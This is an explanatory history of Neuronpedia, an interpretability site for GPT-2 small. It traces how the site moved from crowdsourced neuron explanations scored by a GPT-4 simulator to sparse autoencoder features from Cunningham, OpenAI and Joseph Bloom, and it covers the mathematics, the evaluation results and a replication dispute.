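# Neuronpedia's pivot from neurons to sparse autoencoder features

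## A reference and a game for single neurons, 2023

Neuronpedia is a public website for looking inside language models, the programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Each page documents one small component of a model, with text that activates it and a short description of what it seems to detect. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in the summer of 2023 around the neurons of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. For some months he ran it as a game in which members of the public wrote the descriptions. In early 2024 he dropped the game and rebuilt the site around another kind of component, the feature.

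### Neurons in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which twelve layers read and add to in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP's units are the neurons. Each layer has 3,072, so the whole model has 36,864.

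A single neuron does very little. It has 768 input weights (call them *u*), a constant *b*, and 768 output weights (*v*). If *r* is the residual stream at some token, after a rescaling step, the neuron computes one number, its activation:

*a* = GELU(*u* · *r* + *b*)

The neuron then adds *a* × *v* to the stream. The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to roughly zero, so the neuron's activation stays near zero unless the stream lines up with its input weights. The activation shows what the neuron responds to, but its effect on the model depends on *v* and on how later layers use the result.

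The usual way to study a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model and keep the snippets on which the neuron responds most strongly, called its top activations. If the snippets have something in common, that is a decent guess at the neuron's meaning. This works well for some neurons, such as neuron 2323 in layer 6, for which Neuronpedia shows two explanations that plainly describe the same thing. One, from a user, names "upon" and forms of the verb "use", and the other, from GPT-4 Turbo, is about verbs of utilization or dependence. The explanations for neuron 437 in the same layer vary much more. They include disjointed keywords from news or gaming texts, words with dashes and currency symbols, punctuation before appositives, and "all tokens". Someone has put this neuron in a list of "polysemantic or mysterious neurons".

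A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, unlike a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. If that is right, a better labeller won't help much. On Neuronpedia, a later explanation of the very first neuron of GPT-2 small by GPT-5, a stronger model, is longer but still lists two things, mentions of a specific basketball player and runs of repeated numerals.

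A neuron's top activations can also hide that it responds to several unrelated things. In BERT, an older language model, researchers found a neuron that looked monosemantic on any one dataset, but its apparent meaning changed between datasets. It seemed to respond to song lyrics in trivia questions, historical events on Wikipedia, and taking objects out of containers in books.

### How GPT-4 explained and scored neurons

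Reading snippets by hand is slow, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. On 9 May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, proposed handing the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. It runs as follows:

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on each token.
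2. Show GPT-4 a few of a neuron's top activations, with a number from 0 to 10 beside every token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the explanation alone, without the real activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token of some text. In this role it is the simulator.
4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones. The explanation score is the correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

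In an invented example, a neuron responds to "cat" when a color comes before it. GPT-4 proposes the explanation "cat with a color before it", and the simulator applies this to two fragments. It predicts the correct activation for both cats but gives each color word an intermediate value of 4.

| Token | the | blue | cat | slept | a | white | cat | ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
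| Simulated activation | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.92, a very high score by the standards of the real results.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a stricter test from the same OpenAI paper. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside the running model and measures how much the model's output changes. This change is compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead, and the explanation scores zero if the two are equally large. Because the test required a lot of compute, the OpenAI team mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

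OpenAI's announcement of the same title covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than humans did. Only a little over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring 0.8 or more, and OpenAI said most of those neurons were not very interesting. Even the high scores deserve some suspicion. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's scoring and found a precision of 0.64, meaning that when an explanation implied that the neuron would activate, it was wrong about a third of the time.

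### From reference site to game

Humans' advantage over GPT-4 is a reasonable basis for a crowdsourcing site. Lin had left his previous startup and asked 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, for advice. It put him in touch with William Saunders, who informally advised him on what might be useful to build. Saunders knew the scoring problem well, as the contributions list in the paper by Bills and colleagues credits him with the initial simulation and scoring method.

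Neuronpedia's repository dates from 21 June 2023, according to the code directory ecosyste.ms. The first version was a plain reference. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls combining OpenAI's data and code with data from Neuroscope, a website by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that has a page for each neuron showing its top activations. OpenAI's repository has data for both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, but according to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *automated-interpretability*, the method differed between the two and the results are hard to compare.

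Browsing random neurons by hand turned into a game. Lin announced an experimental beta in July 2023, about three weeks after he started prototyping, and described it as a word association game. In each round, the player saw one neuron, the "puzzle", and its top activations, the "clues". They could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one, or skip. A new explanation went to the simulator, and the player learned whether it had beaten the best score so far. An advanced mode let players enter their own text to see whether the neuron responded, and showed who had written each explanation. The first "campaign" was layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

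Lin imagined millions of people playing the game every day, solving neurons as they solve crosswords, with companies posting new models as new campaigns. One aim was to raise public interest in AI safety for its own sake. Another, by Lin's later account, was to use the scored human explanations to fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

Money was a constraint from the start. Scoring one explanation cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, a cap he then raised to ten. At that price, scoring one explanation per neuron would cost about $740 for layer 6 and nearly $9,000 for the whole model. That is affordable for a small model, but most neurons would need several attempts, and larger models also needed expensive hardware just to test text on them. On the funding site Manifund, Austin Chen gave a $2,500 retroactive grant. He praised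 Neuronpedia's polish but was less sure the work would be useful for technical AI safety.

By autumn, the game had become a pixel-art role-playing game with levels, potions and a shop. Players wrote explanations in Explain Mode and checked other people's in Dig Mode, where they earned "Bones" to spend on hats for themselves and their pets.

### What the players produced

Lin reported that players wrote over 3,000 explanations during the beta period, over half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Players also cast more than 500 votes and verified more than 2,000 explanations. Lin puts the game's final count at over 10,000 user-submitted explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but an early 2024 update on Manifund lists about 20,000 explanations and about 10,000 verifications ("digs"). The update doesn't identify who wrote the explanations. The larger number may include GPT-4's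 own, which would make the two totals compatible.

Beating GPT-4 on score is a weaker result than it sounds, mainly because the scoring often ignored a token's context, as Lin himself pointed out. He gave the example of a neuron whose top activations are all on "cat", in fragments such as "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation should be "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

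The invented neuron from earlier shows one way this can happen. Given the explanation "the word 'cat'", the simulator predicts 10 on both cats and 0 everywhere else. This matches the real activations exactly and scores 1.00, while the more accurate explanation scores 0.92. Adding a third fragment, "my cat sat down", on which the neuron is silent, reverses the ranking. The simulator wrongly predicts 10 on the new "cat", so this explanation drops to 0.77, while the more accurate one stays at 0.92. The ranking therefore depends on whether the scoring text contains near misses. Lin told a commenter on Manifund that the game scored explanations on the top known activating text, where a plain "cat" would rarely appear. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, later described the same weakness using a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Simulation scoring leans towards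 recall, meaning that it rewards an explanation for covering the activating text but penalises it too little for also covering other text.

Some players noticed that incorrect or overly broad explanations could score well. One comment on Neuronpedia refers to "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another calls the top-scoring explanation "accurate by overgeneralizing". One player apologized for spamming answers while trying out phrasings that might score better. Another submitted a second, slightly worse answer because the first did not show as beating GPT. With retries like these, some of the wins over GPT-4 must reflect skill at finding phrasings that scored well with the simulator. Lin published no breakdown, so the number of such wins is unknown.

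He had three fixes in mind: training a model specifically for scoring, using scores from Dig Mode players, and replacing the language model with simple pattern-matching rules. The first was in progress. Dig Mode existed, but he had not yet connected its scores to those in Explain Mode.

### The objection to neurons as the unit

Even with a better score, the site would still have been scoring neurons. In the first announcement, Lin had listed ways the project could fail. The second was that neurons might be the wrong unit for useful interpretability and the site might be unable to adapt to the right one, such as groups of neurons. Readers immediately discussed this risk in their replies.

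Nanda called polysemanticity the core problem and "pretty insurmountable", though he did not think it ruined the website. He suggested a button for marking a neuron as a "polysemantic mess". Lin agreed that he should deal with this before a wider release and listed some options: Nanda's button, votes for more than one explanation, a warning to players, or explanations joined by "or", as in "cat or tomato or purple". Another player proposed a special symbol to separate meanings. Lin noted that a label with four or five meanings would be unwieldy and that players could resubmit it with the order changed, but that separate explanations would need some form of ranked voting.

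These fixes make a page describe a mixed neuron more accurately, but they don't address the other problem with superposition. A concept can also be spread so thinly over many neurons that no single neuron's page would mention it.

A commenter named Adam, who was building a viewer for the residual stream, objected that top activations show what turns a neuron on but not what it reads from the stream or writes back, so two neurons that respond to similar tokens could do quite different things. The first neuron he saw in the game had an automatic explanation about personal emotions that clearly didn't fit, and he struggled to write a better one. OpenAI had conceded much the same point in May, noting that a neuron that activates on periods might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. The objection is partly about what the page displays, so replacing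 neurons with another unit would not answer it unless the display changed too.

The paper that supplied Lin's method already contained some evidence on the choice of unit. The OpenAI team had searched for weighted combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, alternating between writing an explanation and adjusting the weights to fit it. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 these combinations scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for single neurons. The comparison favors the combinations, because the search optimized them for the same score used to evaluate them. Still, the gap is large, and it showed that the layer contained units much easier to explain than single neurons.

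Lin told a questioner on Manifund that the site would probably have to adapt and that this was high on his list. When Hoagy Cunningham, one of several researchers training sparse autoencoders, offered a set of features for layer 6, Lin replied that expanding beyond neurons was a high priority and opened a channel on the project's chat server to work out how to do it.

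## Sparse autoencoders and the first features on the site, 2023 to January 2024

The features that Cunningham offered Lin came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. For each token, the SAE rewrites the model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If neurons have mixed meanings because of superposition, the features may recover the separate concepts.

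### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the model's activation vector at one token. It can be the residual stream or the activations of all the neurons in one MLP. The SAE computes f, a list with one activation for every feature in the dictionary, and uses it to build x̂, an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be inactive on a given token. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, the pattern of activations that the feature stands for. The second formula multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results.

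Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss as small as possible over millions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times λ, a constant the researchers choose. A higher λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The researchers do not specify which concepts the SAE should learn.

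As a toy example, suppose that a layer has only two neurons, and the model uses them for three subjects.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Basketball feature | Cooking feature | French feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| French | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Neuron 1 responds to basketball and French, neuron 2 responds to cooking and French, and no neuron responds to French alone. An SAE with three features can separate the three topics. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two neurons' activations, the French feature can be ReLU(2.5*n*₁ + 2.5*n*₂ − 25), which is 10 on the French text and 0 on the others. The basketball feature can be ReLU(*n*₁ − 0.75*n*₂), which is 0 on the French text because neuron 1's activation there is 6 and neuron 2's is 8. Similarly, the cooking feature can be ReLU(*n*₂ − 1.33*n*₁).

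The features' directions are (1, 0) for basketball, (0, 1) for cooking and (0.6, 0.8) for French, so the SAE rebuilds all three vectors perfectly. It could also rebuild the French vector perfectly without a French feature, by activating basketball at 6 and cooking at 8. But that mixture has a penalty of 14λ and the French feature only 10λ, so training favors the French feature. Every direction must have the same length, because otherwise the SAE could make a direction ten times longer and its activation ten times smaller, and get the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty.

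The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate a feature's strength. When one feature with a true strength of *a* is active, the loss is (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. Real activations are also much messier than the toy ones, with several concepts present at once and at different strengths, so each feature is not guaranteed to have a single meaning.

### Evidence from two papers

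In autumn 2023, two papers tested whether SAE features were easier to understand than neurons. Both used an approach that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had described in a 2022 interim report.

The first paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, came out in September 2023. In it, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, mostly on the residual stream. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU. They scored the features with OpenAI's method, but used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. They tested each explanation on ten text fragments, half strongly activating and half random.

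They compared 150 SAE features with 150 directions from each of four alternatives: single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five features in one dictionary, which is arbitrarily ordered, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

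Coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, so to compare features with neurons, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP layers, where they had "mixed success". They found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, but also many dead ones. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score. The SAEs' reconstructions also lost information. When the researchers replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

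One of their case studies is relevant to the complaint that Neuronpedia showed what activated a neuron but not what the neuron did. They found a feature that responded to apostrophes, removed it from the residual stream, and looked at how the model's predictions changed. The biggest drop was for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in words like "let's". So a feature can have an understandable effect as well as an understandable trigger, though the researchers chose this one as a good example.

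The AI company Anthropic published the second paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), on 4 October. It covered a much simpler model in more depth. The researchers trained a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP and trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 features, of which 168 were dead.

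"Towards Monosemanticity" compared features with neurons most directly through human ratings. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, since top activations alone can hide mixed meanings. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The difference is large, and the blinding makes it more convincing, but it is still one rater's judgment of a tiny model.

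Other tests gave similar results. In one, a language model read an explanation and guessed which tokens the feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. The team also studied a feature for Arabic script in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose to 98% for strong activations and fell to 25% for the weakest. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone browsing neurons would never have found the Arabic feature.

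A Neuronpedia player had suggested that Lin switch to a model trained to avoid polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train such models, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. To explain why, they imagined four equally common subjects, each followed by its own token, and a model with one on/off neuron. If the neuron detects only subject A, the model predicts the next token correctly for A and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so training will tend to produce it.

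Unlike a neuron, which is a fixed part of its model, a feature depends on the particular SAE. When Bricken and colleagues increased the dictionary from 512 features to 4,096, the single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three, and an even larger dictionary had many more. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no clearly correct setting. A site documenting features would therefore have to choose whose features to show or make room for several sets.

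### Features enter the game

Lin had heard about SAEs before either paper came out. When he announced Neuronpedia on the forum LessWrong on 26 July 2023, Cunningham and Logan Riggs, a co-author of the September paper, both replied. They almost certainly did so within the first days or weeks, because Lin's answers to them are among the earliest listed in *All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*, alongside apologies for a crashed server and a broken invitation link. Cunningham's reply also fits an early date, since it pointed to earlier posts and didn't mention a paper.

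Cunningham told Lin that directions, meaning combinations of neurons, were the best current guess at the right unit. He wanted to see how his layer 6 features would compare with neurons when people tried to explain them. Riggs thought Lin should wait more than a month, until researchers had more established dictionaries. He also suggested showing which earlier words had caused an activation, which would help with features such as one that responds to almost any word after "the".

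In the autumn Lin presented version 1.0 of the game on the Effective Altruism Forum, and by then it included features from Cunningham, Riggs and Aidan Ewart. It is unclear whether this happened shortly before or after Anthropic's paper. Lin thanked the three researchers and didn't mention Anthropic. In his later history of the site, he credits Joseph Bloom's direction for the bigger change of early 2024 and again doesn't mention Anthropic's paper. The paper may well have encouraged him, but he was already interested in features before it came out.

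About 3,000 features were not dead, and around 800 of those had fairly low activations. Lin found the features less polysemantic than neurons and thought more computing power would produce better ones. He attributed the small number of features to his lack of GPUs and the researchers' lack of time.

Lin could easily switch the game from neurons to features because a feature, like a neuron, gives one number for each token.

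### Lin's tests of OpenAI's features

In December 2023, OpenAI released an SAE for GPT-2 small with a much larger set of features. Lin (2024) uploaded it to Neuronpedia and described what he found in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, posted on 31 January. The post covers about 325,000 active features from the MLPs of all twelve layers, nearly nine for every neuron in the model. Visitors could now type in text, and the site would run it through GPT-2 small and list the 25 features or neurons with the highest activations.

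He first looked for a feature for the color red. Searching for "red" alone gave a feature that responded to the letters wherever they occurred, including in "Credentials", and was about the color only around 35% of the time. He then searched for "My favorite color is red." and sorted the results by their activation on the last word. The first result also responded to "rediscovered" and "redraw". The second, from layer 1, was the feature he wanted, and its top activations included "red fruit" and "red door".

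To check whether this feature responded to more than the word "red", Lin took its top activating text and changed "red" to "crimson". The activation was much weaker, but "crimson" still had the highest activation of any token in the text, which contained many other colors. He then ran the original search on neurons, and the best match he found was neuron 553 in layer 2, which responded to colors in general.

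The features had an advantage here because there were nine times as many of them and Lin needed only one good match. He also failed to find the opposite case, a feature for color in general. The closest candidate responded to other colors but not to red. The L1 penalty may be the reason. If an SAE's feature for red already includes whatever red shares with other colors, using that feature alone incurs a smaller penalty than using it with a general one, just as the French feature incurred a smaller penalty than the mixture in the toy example.

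For his second test, Lin used a sentence about Homer's *Odyssey*, one of the site's example searches. He counted a match when the token that most activated a feature or neuron in the sentence was also its top activating token elsewhere. All 25 of the top features matched, if "insights" counts as a match for "insight", but only 4 of the top 25 neurons did. When he tried other words, the "insight" feature responded to "insightful" and "intuition" but not to "absurd".

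Lin noticed that 22 of the 25 features came from layer 0. Without that layer, the features still got 22 matches out of 25. He then repeated the search in each layer separately, again counting matches among the top 25.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 17 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
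| Features | 25 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 7 |

In Lin's own numbers, neurons were slightly ahead in layer 8 and level with features in layer 9, although he wrote that features were better in every layer. Over all twelve layers, features matched 204 times out of 300 and neurons 132 times, a clear lead but far smaller than the 25 to 4 of the first result. The first result was probably so lopsided because the site's ranking of results led the search across all layers to compare features from their best layer with neurons from layers close to their worst. Lin mentions that the highest neuron activations tended to be in layers 10 and 11, where neurons matched only 3 times out of 25. The highest feature activations were mostly in layer 0, where features matched every time.

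Lin did not know why the features got worse in later layers, and asked readers for an explanation. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a similar decline in their explanation scores. They suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, but also that later features might be more complex and easier to understand from their effect on the output. Lin's test would miss such features, since it only checked whether two tokens matched. His favorite feature, from layer 7, responded to summaries of stories, which a single top token describes poorly. However, some late features did look bad, including one in layer 11 whose top activations seemed random.

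Lin's comparison was informal. He used one color and one sentence, judged the matches himself, and knew which results were neurons. The results are reasonable evidence that many of OpenAI's features were cleaner than the neurons on the site, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much cleaner.

He also found features that were as confusing as any neuron. One in layer 6 responded to "return" and "back to Ithaca", which are related, but also to "reindeer", "reply" and "reel". Other features were near copies of neurons. For example, a feature and a neuron in layer 5 were both about trains and shipping.

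Another problem was that OpenAI supplied only 20 top activations for each feature, and often all 20 were on the same word. For one feature in layer 3, every example was "love", so GPT-4 explained the feature as being about love. When Lin replaced the word with "like", the feature did not respond, but it did respond to "hate". He guessed that it was about intense feelings, which nobody could have worked out from the 20 examples. He planned to generate new examples and group near-duplicates so that each page would show a wider range of text.

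Lin asked readers which functions would help them and said he would love to see someone use the site in their research. He invited researchers to send him their features and models and offered to host them for free.

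## Joseph Bloom's autoencoders and the decision to pivot, February to March 2024

Joseph Bloom published a set of features two days after Lin invited researchers to send him theirs, and Lin soon uploaded Bloom's set on his own initiative. Bloom had worked as a computational biologist and as a data scientist at a software startup. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy were now mentoring him through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), an AI safety research program.

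In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), posted on 2 February, Bloom released the weights of 12 SAEs and his training code. Each SAE reads the residual stream as it enters one of the model's 12 layers. Each has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions, for a total of 294,912.

### Why the residual stream

Bloom chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. Using the residual stream was less typical for Neuronpedia, since OpenAI's features came from the MLPs and each described what one MLP computed. The residual stream at a given layer is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the model, so its features should show what the model has computed so far. With an SAE at every layer, researchers could also study how later features are built from earlier ones.

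The drawback is repetition, because a concept that enters the stream in layer 3 may still be there in layer 9. The 294,912 features therefore represent a smaller number of distinct concepts. Bloom suggested finding the duplicates as a project for newcomers.

The residual stream is also a harder test for an SAE, because when a researcher replaces the stream with a slightly wrong reconstruction, every later layer must work from that reconstruction alone. Replacing only one MLP's output leaves the rest of the stream intact.

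### How Bloom trained them

A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours and around $10 to train one SAE with about 50,000 features on a billion tokens. Each new SAE took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. At the same hourly rate, all 12 would have cost less than $20.

The hard part was setting the L1 penalty. If the penalty is too strong, many features die, meaning they stop activating. A dead feature can't recover by itself, because ReLU outputs zero for it on every token and small changes to its weights don't change that, so training can't adjust them. If the penalty is too weak, the SAE learns dense features, which are active on more than one token in 100. These improve the reconstruction a great deal but generally seem to have no clear meaning, so an SAE can have excellent statistics and still be of little use. Bloom therefore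 also checked how often each feature activated. He wanted most features to activate between once in 1,000 tokens and once in 100,000.

He credited three techniques with making this easier. The first was learning-rate warmup, which starts training with small changes to the weights and gradually makes them larger. Conmy had found that this kept features from dying early in training.

Bloom also had to choose a starting value for b_dec, the constant that the SAE subtracts from each activation vector and adds back at the end. Following Anthropic's advice, he used the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of the sampled vectors. The features then only have to describe how a token differs from a typical one. This seemed to prevent dense features, though Bloom thought the ordinary average might work just as well.

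Ghost gradients, also from Anthropic, are meant to revive dead features. Once a feature has gone 5,000 training steps without activating, an extra term in the loss trains it to reproduce what the other features have missed. Bloom had previously used resampling, which gives dead features new weights a few times during training. The loss jumped after each round, and he had to wait for it to settle.

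Within a day, someone pointed out an error in Bloom's ghost gradients. ReLU blocks the gradient to a dead feature, so the extra term is supposed to use exp(*z*), where *z* is the feature's input before ReLU. Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(*z*)) instead. For a dead feature, *z* is always negative, so ReLU(*z*) is 0 and the result is exp(0) = 1 for any text. The extra term could still change the feature's direction, but not when the feature activates.

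Bloom disclosed the error at the top of his post and ran new experiments. He concluded that the SAEs were still quite good, but that he had given ghost gradients too much credit. Once he thought the method was working, he had cut the dictionary from about 50,000 features to 25,000, and a smaller dictionary has fewer dead features even without ghost gradients. A corrected version of the method did reduce the number of dead features.

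### The results

Bloom's main test was to replace the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well GPT-2 small still predicted text. The loss in the last column is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Layer | L0 | Features alive | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 80.0% | 99.2% | 3.32 |
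| 3 | 25.8 | 86.3% | 97.0% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 100% | 93.9% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 100% | 92.1% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 100% | 91.1% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 100% | 93.3% | 3.57 |
| Original model | | | | 3.3 |

The SAEs were sparse, with between 12 and 71 of each one's 24,576 features active on an average token. Across all 12 SAEs, about 18,000 features (6%) were dead, nearly all in the first four layers. In a companion report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom suggested that the later layers might need larger dictionaries.

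In the worst layer, the loss rose by 0.27, as if the typical probability of the correct token had fallen from 3.7% to 2.8%. Cunningham and colleagues had measured a larger increase on a different model, where perplexity rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to a rise in loss of 0.47. Variance explained, the share of the variation in the stream that the SAE captures, was a poor predictor of the rise in loss. The layer 3 SAE missed 3% of the variance and raised the loss by about 0.18, while the layer 6 SAE missed twice as much and raised it by only 0.14, so some small parts of the stream must strongly affect the model's predictions.

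L0 mostly rises with depth, and it isn't clear why. Bloom relayed an explanation from Georg Lang, which starts from the fact that later layers have larger activation vectors. Doubling a vector quadruples the squared error but only doubles the L1 penalty, so the same L1 coefficient enforces sparsity less strongly. This is true for the standard loss, but a commenter on the post asked why Bloom's code divided the squared error by the length of the vector (measured from the average). If Bloom trained the SAEs with that code, both terms would double and Lang's explanation would fail. L0 may also rise because later layers represent more things at once.

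### Is a loss increase of 0.3 small?

Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good". One commenter objected that a loss increase of 0.3 was roughly the difference between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. By that measure, inserting a single SAE could do as much damage as making the model seven times smaller. If all 12 were inserted at once, the errors might add up or even compound.

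Another commenter guessed that this was about right, but pointed out that the Pythia figures came from different text and a different tokenizer, and that there was no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. Bloom largely agreed, and said the post should claim only that the scores were good compared with his previous ones. He had not tried several SAEs at once, but he had sometimes seen errors from an early layer spread to later ones. He also gave an analogy that weakened his own case, saying that a bacterium dies if a biologist misreads one or two letters of a gene and puts the result back into the cell.

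The argument then turned to whether the loss mattered. A defender said that SAEs could explain narrow tasks, or help people monitor a model, without matching its full performance. The critic replied that almost any method can reconstruct the activations perfectly on a narrow enough set of texts, so success there does not show that the model computes with those features. The defender doubted that a model has a small set of general algorithms, and thought it might be a huge collection of rough rules.

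They did not settle the matter. The critic's worry applies directly to a site like Neuronpedia, because a feature can have a clear page even if the model hardly uses it.

### The failed replication

Sam Marks, who was also training SAEs, raised a second challenge after running his own evaluation code on two of Bloom's SAEs, for layers 1 and 7. According to their exchange in *All of Joseph Bloom's Comments + Replies*, Marks got losses of 6.45 and 4.38 on OpenWebText, where Bloom had reported 3.33 and 3.45. A loss of 6.45 would mean that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 0.16%. Marks thought it equally likely that the bug was his or Bloom's.

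Bloom first suspected his own figures, which might have come from one very small batch at the end of training. When a more thorough evaluation still gave low losses, he suggested that Marks had used the wrong activations, different text, or a lot of padding (filler tokens that lengthen short texts to a standard length). He then thought the cause was the handling of b_dec, but withdrew this after checking more of Marks's SAEs. Logan Riggs found that the cause was text length. Bloom had trained and tested his SAEs on texts of 128 tokens, while Marks had used texts of any length. When Marks kept to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

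Neither of them had made a coding error, but the SAEs had a serious limitation. GPT-2 small can process 1,024 tokens, and the SAEs were reliable on only about the first eighth of that. Marks's own SAEs, for a Pythia model, did not have this problem. One likely reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the residual stream, and Bloom's SAEs had not been trained on the vectors for later positions. Pythia encodes position differently. Marks had also trained on texts of varying length, which may have helped. Tests later in February confirmed the decline on long texts and showed that it was worst in the early layers.

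Marks suggested publishing the loss both for the training length and for longer texts. He warned that if people used the SAEs on ordinary inputs, "things will go off the rails pretty quickly". Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page now lists the context size of 128 among the SAE's settings. Bloom's own dashboards were unaffected because he had made them from 24,576 texts of exactly 128 tokens. But when a visitor pastes in a long article, the activations for most of it are unreliable.

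### RES-JB on Neuronpedia

Lin announced in the comments that he had already put some of the features on his site. He told Bloom that they were "really fantastic" and that he hoped Bloom wouldn't mind. He had generated activation data for about the first 3,000 features in each layer, which together made about as many features as GPT-2 small has neurons. He didn't know how to credit Bloom, so he labelled the features RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom".

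Lin had also added what he called the "Anthropic dashboard", a page layout that shows the text that activates a feature and the output tokens the feature promotes. Callum McDougall had reproduced the layout from Anthropic's work, and Bloom had used McDougall's version in his post. Visitors could write explanations of features and have them scored immediately. In Lin's example, an explanation of a Star Wars feature in layer 5 scored 96 out of 100. Visitors could not yet search the features or test them on new text.

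Nanda, who had called polysemanticity "pretty insurmountable" the previous summer, welcomed the upload. "I expect this to go much better than neuron interpretability," he wrote. He was one of Bloom's mentors and so hardly a neutral judge of the work, but he had formed his opinion of neurons long before this project.

The rest of the features followed within weeks, bringing the total to about 295,000 dashboards. The game had already included about 3,000 SAE features from Cunningham, Riggs and Ewart, and the site also had a set from OpenAI that was slightly larger than Bloom's. Bloom's features were the first on the site to cover the residual stream at every layer, and the first whose pages showed effects as well as triggers. Lin could also generate his own examples instead of being limited to the 20 per feature that OpenAI had supplied. Perhaps most importantly, Bloom used the features every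 day and could tell Lin what the site was missing.

### The end of the game

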